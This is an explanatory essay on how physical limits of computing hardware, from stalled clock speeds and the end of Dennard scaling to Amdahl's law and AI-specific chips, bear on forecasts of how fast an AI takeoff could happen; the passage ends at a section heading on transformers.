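# Physical limits of computing hardware and the speed of AI takeoff

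## What are takeoff arguments about, and which facts about chips do they rest on?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Guesses about its length range from days to decades. The length matters because a short takeoff would leave governments, companies and safety researchers little time to notice a problem and respond. People who expect a short takeoff mostly argue that AI will take over improving AI, and that each improvement will then speed up the next. But AI research runs on computer chips, which are subject to physical limits. Chip clock speeds stopped rising much in the mid-2000s, and later gains came largely from running more circuits in parallel.

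### Good's intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that people would never need to invent anything else after that first machine, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

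This reasoning implies that machines would keep improving, but it doesn't establish how fast. It would hold even if each machine took ten years to build its successor, or if each were only slightly better than the last. Whether the explosion takes a weekend or a century depends on how much each generation improves on the one before and how long it takes to build.

Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and guessed that computers would eventually exceed the brain's pulse speed by a factor of about a million. But he doubted that speed would be enough. The human cortex has billions of neurons working at the same time, far more parallel activity than any computer of the 1960s could manage, so he thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel". He allowed that a machine with reliable parts might need fewer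 operations than the brain. He also thought that storing knowledge was easier than retrieving it. A computer could already hold the ten million statements that a person might learn in a lifetime, but finding the right one quickly would probably take parallel hardware.

### How fast is fast?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the speed of takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He treats the rate of improvement as the effort put into making a system smarter divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. On this view, hardware might offer little resistance, since a project can buy more of it. The notes also include an objection from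 the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks faster thought cannot speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon become the limit.

More recent forecasters tend to measure takeoff in months and years. The *Takeoff speeds report* from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, treats a month as fast and 50 years as slow. It mainly measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. It also separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, because regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could hold back the effects of AI that already exists.

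The same report gives a definition from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, based on economic output. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would mean faster growth than any on record. At the 2019 rate, world output would take about 19 years to double.

Forecasts for the final stretch are short but very spread out. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the forecasters gives a 30% chance that less than a year will separate AI that can do all of a leading project's coding from superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance of less than three years is 60%. In the group's simulations, some takeoffs finish within months of the full automation of AI research. Others fizzle out and resume only when more compute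 arrives. (Compute is the amount of calculation available, or the hardware that supplies it.)

An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea than a takeoff. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI could also far surpass human ability without this acceleration, if progress continued at its present pace for long enough.

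### Three feedback loops

Good treated machines designing machines as a single activity. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides it into three feedback loops that differ greatly in how much they depend on the physical world.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other techniques that go into AI, and the better AI then improves them further. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. The better chips are then used to train and run better AI. The chip production loop also needs robots, which work with AI to mine raw materials and to build and run chip factories. The extra chips are then used to make better AI and better robots.

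Forethought estimates that one cycle of the software loop takes about three months, the time needed to train a new leading model. New chip technology takes many months to reach factories and yield a useful stock of chips, and building new factories takes years. These delays might all shrink once AI does the work, but Forethought expects their order to stay the same. It also expects AI to automate the three kinds of work in that order. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies own the records of how they do it. Much of the knowledge behind chipmaking is held outside AI companies and passes from master to apprentice, and chipmaking experiments happen in the physical world.

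Chan and colleagues concentrate on software for a similar reason. They point out that a better AI system can contribute to further AI research almost at once, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. AI already writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. They therefore worry most about a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, code and data drive the acceleration while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

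A fixed stock of chips still limits a takeoff, because every new model has to train on those chips and every automated researcher has to run on them. A year leaves time for about four three-month training runs, but a takeoff of a few days leaves time for none and would have to work by improving existing models. Developers can fine-tune a finished model much faster than they can train a new one, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such shortcuts can go.

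### Chips, training and inference

A transistor is a microscopic switch that a voltage turns on or off. A few transistors wired together can perform a simple logical operation, and some thousands can multiply two numbers. A processor is a chip that uses such circuits to carry out the instructions in a program. Its clock is a regular electrical pulse that synchronizes the circuits, and the calculation moves forward one step with each pulse. Clock frequency is the number of pulses per second, measured in hertz, so a three-gigahertz processor takes three billion steps a second.

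A laptop's main processor is a central processing unit, or CPU, which is designed to run one sequence of instructions as quickly as possible. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, were first made for drawing images, which requires repeating the same small calculation for many dots on a screen. AI needs the same kind of bulk arithmetic. According to NVIDIA, a GPU runs thousands of sequences of instructions in parallel, each more slowly than a CPU would, but gets much more total work done. It uses more of its transistors for processing data, while a CPU uses more for storing data nearby and for controlling which instructions run next. The online guide ai-hpc gives typical clock speeds of 3 to 5 gigahertz for CPUs and 1.5 to 2.5 for GPUs, so the chips used for modern AI run at about half the clock speed of an ordinary computer's processor.

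They make up for it in size and number. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, each about as large as chip-printing equipment can make. A data centre is a building that houses many such chips, along with their power supply, cooling and the network that lets them work on the same job.

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. The model predicts the next token in some text, which is a word or a piece of one, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this with more text an enormous number of times. Many chips can work on different passages at once, but each update starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Developers usually add a later stage in which the model attempts problems,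 such as mathematics or coding problems, and learns from which attempts succeed.

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to an expert assessment summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Open Philanthropy puts the A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, one A100 would need about 32,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If the work divided perfectly, 100,000 A100s would need a little under four months.

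Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in the user's text, computes one token, adds it to the text and then computes the next, so a long answer, or long reasoning before an answer, takes many steps in sequence. The hardware can run a huge number of these sequences at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day, or roughly 100 million a second, though each conversation runs far more slowly than that.

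### Throughput and latency

Suppose a bakery needs three hours to turn flour into a loaf. The dough has to be mixed before it can rise, and it has to rise before it can be baked. Baking is a serial step, which means it can't begin until an earlier step has finished. If the bakery hires a thousand more bakers and gives each one an oven, it will make about a thousand times as many loaves a day, but a customer who orders one loaf at noon will still have to wait until three. The number of loaves per day is the bakery's throughput, and the three-hour wait is its latency.

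Bandwidth is the corresponding measure for deliveries, the number of loaves the vans can carry to the shops per hour. A second van doubles the bandwidth but doesn't shorten the drive. In computing, the loaves are data, and the vans are the connections inside a chip or between chips.

Extra ovens speed up a big order only up to a point. If a loaf takes three hours, one oven baking one loaf at a time would need about four months for a thousand loaves. A thousand ovens would need three hours, and so would ten thousand. More workers finish a divisible job sooner until only the serial steps are left. After that, adding workers only increases output.

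Much of the work in a training run can be split across many chips, although the run also contains a long series of updates that must happen one after another. A single line of reasoning is harder to split. This matters for takeoff because Chan and colleagues expect automation to produce a research workforce that is larger, smarter and faster than today's. Buying chips makes that workforce larger but does much less to make any one researcher think faster. If research contains long chains of serial steps, a larger workforce could spend much of its time waiting for earlier steps to finish.

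### A ceiling, a speed limit, or neither

Physical limits could affect a takeoff in different ways. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) distinguishes an upper limit on how capable AI can become from a lower limit on the "generation time", which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes.

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Forethought very roughly estimates that it could grow by 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) through better software, about 6 more through better chip technology, and 5 through more chip production powered from Earth. If those figures are even half right, the ultimate limits of physics would not stop a takeoff early. Ord warns that progress could stall well below those limits, because silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data may each reach their own limits first.

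A floor under the generation time could slow a takeoff even if there were still plenty of room for improvement. If each trip round the loop doubles some measure of ability, that measure grows sixteenfold in a year with three-month trips and more than a quadrillionfold with one-week trips. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can fall anywhere near zero. Some loops do take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software that surrounds a model, but Ord expects these to stop producing gains soon if nothing else improves. By contrast, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method could take decades.

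A shortage of chips or electricity could also hold AI back long before either of these limits did. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats physical compute as a cap on the capabilities anyone can deploy, and suggests that power, cooling and data-centre construction may become constraints well before the fundamental limits of computation. For illustration, it supposes that superintelligence needs a hundred times the compute of human-level AI and that capacity grows by about a quarter each year. If there were no spare capacity at the start, building enough for superintelligence would then take about twenty years. Faster construction or more efficient software would shorten the wait.

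It is also possible that none of these limits would bind during the takeoff itself. Better software might keep getting more out of the chips already in place, or the world might own far more hardware than the first powerful systems need. The question is therefore whether hardware limits cap how far AI can go, how fast it can get there, or neither.

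## Why did processor clocks stop getting faster?

A faster clock shortens every calculation, including the serial steps that extra chips can't shorten. For about three decades, clock speeds rose reliably. Intel's first microprocessor ran at up to 740 kilohertz in 1971, as Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues report in *CPU DB*, a history of 790 processors. By the end of 2004, the company's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times as many steps per second, but the rise nearly stopped after that.

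Processor clocks stopped getting faster because of heat. A chip turns the electricity it uses into heat, and by the early 2000s the fastest processors were giving off about as much as a fan and a heat sink could carry away. Clocks could rise for so long because smaller transistors use less energy each time they switch. But much of that saving came from lowering the voltage, which almost stopped falling in the early 2000s.

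### Dennard scaling

To send a signal, a transistor charges or discharges the wire and the other transistors connected to its output. The energy this takes depends on the voltage (V), which is the electrical pressure that pushes the charge, and on the capacitance (C), which is how much charge the wire and transistors hold per volt. Charging them and draining them again turns C × V² of energy into heat. The voltage counts twice because doubling it puts twice as much charge on the wire and also gives each unit of charge twice the energy. If the transistor does this f times a second, its power consumption is:

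P = C × V² × f

On a real chip, most transistors don't switch on any given clock tick, so the average power is much lower than if they all did. This doesn't affect a comparison between two generations of chips, as long as the same share of transistors switches in both.

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out what would happen if engineers shrank every dimension of a transistor and lowered its voltage by the same factor. The usual factor was 1.4 per generation, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). A transistor 1.4 times shorter and 1.4 times narrower takes up about half the area.

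When every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of 1.4, its capacitance falls by the same factor. Capacitance is proportional to the area of two facing surfaces divided by the gap between them, and the area halves while the gap shrinks by a factor of 1.4. Engineers also lower the voltage by a factor of 1.4. The transistor then has half as much charge to move and a current 1.4 times smaller to move it with, so it finishes 1.4 times sooner and the clock can run 1.4 times faster. Switching power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency. The lower capacitance and higher frequency cancel out, and the voltage squared halves, so each transistor uses half the power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power per square millimetre doesn't change.

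Under the rule engineers call Dennard scaling, a new chip of the same size had twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often, and gave off no more heat than the old one.

If engineers shrink the transistor without lowering the voltage, the lower capacitance and higher frequency still cancel out, but V² no longer falls. Each transistor therefore uses as much power as before, and twice as many fit in the same area.

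| Change in one generation | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | unchanged |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | unchanged |
| Area per transistor | ÷ 2 | ÷ 2 |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged | × 2 |

Five generations of this would multiply the heat from each square millimetre by 32. Even if the clock speed and voltage stay fixed, the heat still rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation, because the power used by each transistor falls by a factor of 1.4 while the number of transistors doubles.

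### Why the voltage stopped falling

The industry never followed Dennard's rule exactly. Through the 1980s and into the 1990s, manufacturers kept their chips at 5 volts so that they would work with other components. They could do this because they had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses almost no power except when it changes state. A CMOS processor needed only about a tenth of the power of a similar chip of the older type, according to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues. The voltage began to fall in the mid-1990s, but Danowitz and colleagues estimate that it fell only about as fast as the square root of the transistor's size, more slowly than the rule requires.

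It slowed sharply in the early 2000s, starting with the 130-nanometre generation. (Manufacturers name chip generations after a length, and a nanometre is a billionth of a metre.) The obstacle was leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is supposed to be off.

When a transistor is off, an energy barrier keeps most electrons from crossing it. Applying a voltage to its control terminal, the gate, lowers the barrier, and the voltage needed to turn the transistor on is called its threshold voltage. But heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, so a few always have enough to cross even when the transistor is off. Their number grows by about a factor of ten for every tenth of a volt that the threshold is lowered, according to the National Research Council.

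Threshold voltages were once around 0.8 volts, where leakage was so small that engineers could let it multiply for several generations with little effect. But lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 volts increases leakage about 10,000 times, and lowering it another tenth of a volt brings the total increase to about 100,000 times. By the 90-nanometre generation, leakage had become a significant part of a chip's total power. Making transistors smaller doesn't solve the problem, because the spread of the electrons' energies depends on temperature, which doesn't fall as transistors shrink. Horowitz and colleagues point out that Dennard had noted this limit in the original paper.

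Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold would make a chip slower, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. Designers therefore had to trade leakage against speed. Horowitz and colleagues cite Nose and Sakurai's finding that a chip uses the least power for a given speed when its leakage is about 30% of the power it spends on switching. On this account, the heavy leakage of fast chips was deliberate, because a higher threshold would have required a higher supply voltage and used more power overall.

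As a result, supply voltages settled at around one volt. Industry roadmap figures in Kogge's lecture *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design* (2011, later updated) show a drop from 1.8 volts in 2000 to 1.1 in 2005. They project a further drop of only 0.4 volts, to 0.7, by 2024.

Current also leaked through the gate's insulation. Dennard's rule requires this layer to get thinner along with everything else, and by 2001 the insulation in Intel's experimental transistors was 0.8 nanometres thick, or about three atoms. Electrons can pass straight through a layer that thin by quantum tunnelling. Intel (2001) said this leakage was becoming one of the largest drains on a chip's power, and proposed a new insulating material that had the same electrical effect in a thicker layer and reduced the leakage by a factor of more than 10,000. Intel (2007) announced that its 45-nanometre chips would use new materials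 for both the insulation and the gate. This fixed the leak through the insulation, but electrons could still get over the barrier, so the voltage stayed near one volt.

### How designers used up the room for heat

The National Research Council puts the limit for cooling a processor with air at about 130 watts, and getting close to that requires a massive heat sink and a fan. The Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz put the practical limit for desktop computers and servers at around 100 watts in a 2014 talk (Lipsky 2014, *ISSCC Keynote*).

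By the time the voltage stopped falling, the heat from each square millimetre of chip had risen about thirtyfold since the mid-1980s. If the industry had followed Dennard's rule from the start, its chips would have been well below these limits. The years at 5 volts account for some of the increase, but Horowitz and colleagues attribute it mainly to designers' efforts to make processors faster, which included raising the clock much faster than the transistors were improving.

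*Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) measured the gap in Intel's own chips. Scaling theory accounted for a 43% rise in clock speed per generation, but clock speed had been doubling. Better circuits explained part of the difference. The rest came from pipelining, which divides the work on each instruction into stages, like an assembly line. With shorter stages, the signal passes through fewer transistors per tick, so the clock can tick faster. Intel's 386 (1985) had two stages, while the last major version of the Pentium 4 had more than thirty. At the end of the 1980s, one clock tick lasted as long as a simple circuit took to switch 60 to 90 times. By 2003 or 2004, it lasted only 12 to 25 switches.

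Shortening pipeline stages raises f in the power formula without lowering C or V, so the faster clocks produced more heat. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that without such changes, processors in the early 2010s would have run at only about 500 megahertz. Designers therefore reached the cooling limit years earlier than they would have if clocks had risen only as fast as transistors improved.

Chipmakers raised clock speeds because competitors were selling faster chips and because the other obvious way to speed up a single processor, building it out of more transistors, worked poorly. Engineers at Intel had a rule of thumb, named after their colleague Fred Pollack, that doubling a processor's area made it only about 1.4 times as fast.

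Better cooling would not have kept the trend going for long. The National Research Council compared Intel's 486 with the Pentium 4 after removing the effect of better manufacturing. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast but used 23 times as much power. Across the processors between them, power use rose roughly in proportion to performance raised to the exponent 1.73. On that curve, a chip using ten times as much power would be less than four times as fast. At the pace of the 1990s, when clocks doubled about every two years, a tenfold improvement in cooling would have sustained the trend for less than four years.

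Power and cost therefore limit clock speeds, though individual transistors can switch much faster. According to Intel's *From Rock 'n' Roll to Hafnium*, a single transistor of the 2007 generation could switch on and off 300 billion times a second, about a hundred times the clock speed of an ordinary processor. A processor's clock can't run that fast because a signal has to pass through many transistors during each tick, and because billions of transistors switching at that rate would produce far too much heat.

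### The forecasts and what happened

Intel's engineers foresaw the power problem. Borkar calculated in 1999 that if existing trends continued, a processor would use about 2,000 watts by 2010, or about 10,000 if the voltage stopped falling. But the company kept forecasting much faster clocks. Bekker (2000) reported in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* that Intel planned to build 10-gigahertz processors within five to ten years. Intel (2001) predicted in June that chips would approach 20 gigahertz in about 2007.

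The boldest forecast came from Patrick Gelsinger, an Intel executive, who predicted in a February 2001 conference talk, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, that processors would run at 20 to 30 gigahertz by 2010 (Gelsinger, 2001). He also showed that existing trends would lead to "prohibitively large" power consumption, and said that business as usual would not work. He was probably confident partly because an earlier forecast had been too cautious. In 1989 he and others at Intel had predicted that a processor would run at over 250 megahertz in 2000, and the company reached several times that speed. Clock speeds had risen fiftyfold in the 1990s, with better manufacturing contributing a factor of about 13 and better design a factor of about 4.

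Clocks kept rising for another three years. The Pentium 4 reached 2 gigahertz in August 2001 (Intel, 2001) and 3.4 gigahertz in February 2004 (Intel, 2004). Then, in May 2004, Intel cancelled Tejas and Jayhawk, the next generation of its Pentium 4 and Xeon processors. They had been due in the second quarter of 2005, according to The Register's *Intel to 'ditch' Pentium 4 core after Prescott* (2004). R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to the power used by high-frequency chips and the difficulty of making them in the 90-nanometre generation. Intel moved its engineers to chips with two processors each, and brought those forward by 12 to 18 months.

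In October Intel also cancelled a 4-gigahertz version of the existing Pentium 4, leaving the 3.8-gigahertz model as its fastest for the foreseeable future (Gruener, *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*). The Register (2004) still predicted that Intel would probably pass 4 gigahertz in 2006, but Intel didn't.

Typical CPUs still run at 3 to 5 gigahertz. If clocks had kept doubling every two years after 2004, they would have reached nearly 8,000 gigahertz by 2026. Forecasters eventually adjusted to the slowdown, and the 2013 edition of the industry's roadmap, which Kogge reproduces, projected a top speed of 6.2 gigahertz for 2024. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, a desktop chip released in 2024, can reach that speed in short bursts.

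Takeoff forecasts also rely on extending trends in computing, and the clock forecasts show that this can fail even when the forecasters understand the technology. Gelsinger had correctly identified the obstacle, but he seems to have assumed that engineers would get round it, as they had earlier ones, in a way that let clocks keep rising. Engineers did find ways to keep improving computers, but they did not produce a 20-gigahertz processor.

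### Moore's law continued

The same forecasts were much more accurate about transistor counts. Intel had predicted a billion transistors on a processor by about 2007, and the chips it released that November had 820 million. Intel missed its clock speed forecast for the same year by a factor of five or more.

People often confuse Dennard scaling with Moore's law, which describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip, not their switching speed or power use. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years. Dennard scaling was why doubling the number of transistors also made chips faster without producing more heat. As long as both trends held, it was easy to treat them as one.

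The number of transistors on a chip kept growing after the mid-2000s, when most of the power savings from Dennard scaling had gone. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a blog post from February 2026, argues that chips would eventually have melted if manufacturers had kept adding transistors without those savings. Holding the clock steady prevented part of the extra heat. Small reductions in voltage and circuits that switch off unused parts of the chip also helped. Danowitz and colleagues found that such improvements in design had cut power about eightfold compared with a scaled-up 386, but this saving had stopped growing by the early 2010s.

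NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, about 400 times as many as Intel's chips of 2007, which is a doubling roughly every two years. This overstates the recent trend, because some of the increase comes from Rubin using much more silicon. The Shape of Code says that transistors began shrinking more slowly around 2014, and that the names of chip generations no longer correspond to any length on the chip. Still, chip designers after 2004 had far more transistors to work with and no practical way to run them much faster, so they used them to build more processors on each chip.

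## What did parallel hardware make faster, and what did it leave slow?

In 2005, Intel and AMD, the two main makers of PC processors, began selling desktop chips that each contained two processors, called cores. Core counts have grown since, and AMD's largest server chip of 2024 has 192. Extra cores let a chip run more sequences of instructions at once, but they don't speed up any single sequence.

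Adding cores let chips do more work with limited power. Switching power is proportional to the voltage squared times the clock frequency, and a slower processor can run at a lower voltage. If voltage and frequency both fall by 20%, power falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of what it was, or about half. Two of these slower cores use about as much power as one fast processor and do 1.6 times as much work, as long as there is enough work for both.

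Until then, a company could leave its software untouched for years and it would still run faster on each new computer. Sutter (2005), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, warned readers of the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's that this was ending. A program written as one sequence of instructions uses only one core. To gain from the others, programmers have to divide the work into parts that can run at the same time and stop those parts from interfering with one another. Sutter thought this was the biggest change in software development since object-oriented programming, a way of organising code that spread through the industry in the 1990s.

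### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Some jobs divide easily among processors. A web server with 192 cores can handle 192 visitors at once, because one visitor's request rarely depends on another's. But most jobs contain at least a few serial steps, which must run one after another. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that these steps would limit how much many processors could speed up a job.

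Suppose a job takes one hour on one processor. A share p of that hour is work that n processors can divide among themselves, and the rest is serial. The serial part still takes 1 − p of an hour, and the parallel part now takes p/n. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 95% of a one-hour job can run in parallel, the other three minutes must run serially. Extra processors can shrink the 57 parallel minutes to almost nothing, but the job will still take at least three minutes, so no number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast.

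| Parallel share of the job | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Unlimited processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 17× | 19.6× | 20× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 9.9× | 91× | 500× | 1,000× |

A job must be almost perfectly parallel to make full use of a large machine. On 100,000 chips, the speed-up is halved if just one part in 100,000 of the work has to run serially. Amdahl's law, which gives this result, overestimates the speed-up because it leaves out the time processors spend exchanging data and waiting for one another.

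John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) that people usually use a bigger machine to run a bigger job in the same time, rather than to finish the same job sooner. A weather office that gets a much larger computer divides the atmosphere into smaller cells and produces a better forecast by the usual deadline. The smaller cells add parallel work, while serial steps such as loading the program take about as long as before.

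Gustafson therefore started from the parallel machine and let p be the share of its running time that goes to parallel work. A single processor would need n times as long for that part, which gives:

scaled speed-up = (1 − p) + p × n

With p at 95% and 1,000 processors, the speed-up is 950. Gustafson and his colleagues had enlarged three scientific problems to fill a machine with 1,024 processors and measured speed-ups of more than 1,000.

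The two formulas are consistent. The serial part of Gustafson's enlarged job is only about 0.005% of the work that a single processor would have to do, and putting that share into Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 950. Both formulas are relevant to a takeoff. Gustafson's fits a developer who wants a much larger model after the usual three months of training, while Amdahl's fits one who wants today's model retrained in an afternoon.

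### The slow growth of single processors

*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the first chapter of a standard textbook by Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, tracks processor speed since 1978, measured with test programs that the industry uses to compare computers.

| Period | Growth in speed per year | Speed-up from ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 9× |
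| 1986–2003 | 52% | 66× |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 8× |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | under 3.1× |
| 2015–2022 | 9% | 2.4× |

The 2019 edition, whose chart appears in lecture slides from Florida State University, put the last figure lower, at 3.5% a year since 2015. Even 9% may be too high for a truly serial program. Since 2007 the fastest results have come from software that automatically spreads part of the work over several cores, so the chart no longer isolates the speed of one core. Estimates from the early years of multicore chips were also uncertain. NVIDIA's Bill Dally had predicted 19% a year for single-threaded programs, meaning those that run as one sequence, but later put the real figure closer to 5%, according to *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012).

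Clock speeds have almost stopped rising, so much of the remaining growth has come from doing more per clock cycle. A modern core looks ahead in the program for instructions that don't depend on one another and runs several of them at once. About a quarter of instructions are branches, where the next step depends on a result the core may not have yet, so it soon has to guess. A core with 60 instructions in progress has about 15 branches among them. To be 90% sure that all 15 guesses are right, it has to get each one right 99.3% of the time, and few programs are that predictable. When a guess is wrong, the core discards the work that followed it and wastes the energy that work used.

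### A forecast for 2024

By 2011 some researchers doubted that adding cores would keep making chips faster for long either. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) asked whether a chip of 2024 would be 32 times as fast as one of 2008, as five doublings of the number of cores might suggest. To find the best possible chip in each generation, they combined forecasts of transistor improvements, data on 152 real processors, and a model of how well programs could use more cores.

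Using the industry's own roadmap, the paper projected an average speed-up of only 7.9 times over a four-core Intel chip. More cautious assumptions about transistors gave 3.7 times. The paper calls the first result "a nearly 24-fold gap" from the target of 32 times, but that figure is 32 minus 7.9. The target is about four times the projected speed-up.

One cause was power. Transistors were shrinking faster than their power use was falling, so a chip could hold more cores than it could run at once. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues calculated that 21% of the area they set aside for cores would have to stay switched off in the 22-nanometre generation, and more than half at 8 nanometres. Engineers call this unpowered area dark silicon. The other cause was that parts of the programs could not run in parallel. The study used twelve test programs for jobs such as video encoding and pricing financial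 options, and the share of each program that could run in parallel ranged from 75% to 99.99%. Even with practically unlimited power, eight of the twelve sped up no more than tenfold.

It is hard to score the forecast exactly because the industry didn't keep to the forecast's assumptions. The researchers assumed the cores would have 125 watts and a fixed area of silicon, but AMD's 192-core chip can draw 500 watts. Core counts also kept rising well past 2014, even though the researchers thought the multicore era might be over by then. But their pessimism looks about right for ordinary programs. The textbook's growth rates imply that processors became roughly six times as fast between 2008 and 2024 on its test programs, which differ from the study's and are less parallel.

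AI chips improved far more over the same period. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and computing, lists a peak speed of 6.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second for NVIDIA's GTX 280, a graphics chip from 2008, and 2.2 × 10¹⁵ for the B200, an AI chip that NVIDIA announced in 2024. The B200 is about 3,500 times as fast and uses roughly four times the power, so performance per watt rose more than 800-fold. These are peak rates for one kind of arithmetic, and few programs get close to them, but the gap between 3,500 and 7.9 is far too large for that to explain.

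Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues left out specialised circuits and chose programs of many kinds. When they tried their method on ray tracing, a graphics calculation that is almost entirely parallel, the best chip had 4,864 cores and only 8% of its area was dark. They also concluded that further progress would require radically different designs. AI turned out to be ideally suited to such designs.

### Why neural networks suited GPUs

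A neural network is a series of layers, and a layer mostly multiplies and adds. Each output of a layer is the sum of all its inputs, with each input first multiplied by a parameter. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs therefore needs a million multiplications. None of them depends on any other, so a chip with a million multipliers could do them all in one step. Adding up the 1,000 products for each output takes ten more steps, because the chip can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. The layer contains about two million operations, but the longest sequence that must run in order has only about eleven.

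GPUs already did this kind of work for video games. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network that they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They had trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580s, which were gaming graphics cards. A GTX 580 has 512 simple cores running at 1.54 gigahertz, and each can do one multiplication and one addition per tick. That gives 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which matches Epoch AI's table. The total is high because there are so many cores, each running at less than half the clock speed of the Pentium 4 in 2004.

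Once there was a market for AI, designers built circuits specifically for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that a layer works with. An ordinary core has to fetch and interpret an instruction for every few calculations, which takes energy and space. A matrix unit performs a whole block of multiplications and additions for each instruction. NVIDIA added matrix units, called tensor cores, to its V100 in 2017. In Epoch AI's table, the V100 performs 3.1 × 10¹³ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers with its ordinary cores and about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ with its tensor cores, a fourfold gain on the same chip.

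Google went further with the TPU, a chip designed around one large matrix unit. The first version had 65,536 multipliers and ran at only 700 megahertz, a lower clock speed than a fast home computer had in 2000. Jouppi, Young and colleagues reported in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) that it ran Google's neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its time.

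Designers also shortened the numbers that chips work with. Computers usually store a number with a fractional part in 32 or 64 bits (binary digits), but neural networks work well with fewer, and a multiplier circuit for shorter numbers is smaller and uses less energy. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the B200 is about 100 times as fast as the GTX 280, mainly because it has far more transistors. Matrix units and shorter numbers increase its speed by another factor of about 35.

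That second factor will be hard to repeat. Common formats for AI have already shrunk to 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch AI says there is little or no room to go further. Specialised designs in general may offer one large gain, after which further gains depend on manufacturing again. According to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019) on *The Accelerator Wall*, a study of specialised chips for several uses, almost all of the true gains came from better transistors. Given the factor of 35, this is too strong for AI chips between 2008 and 2024, but it may describe the next decade better.

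### Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

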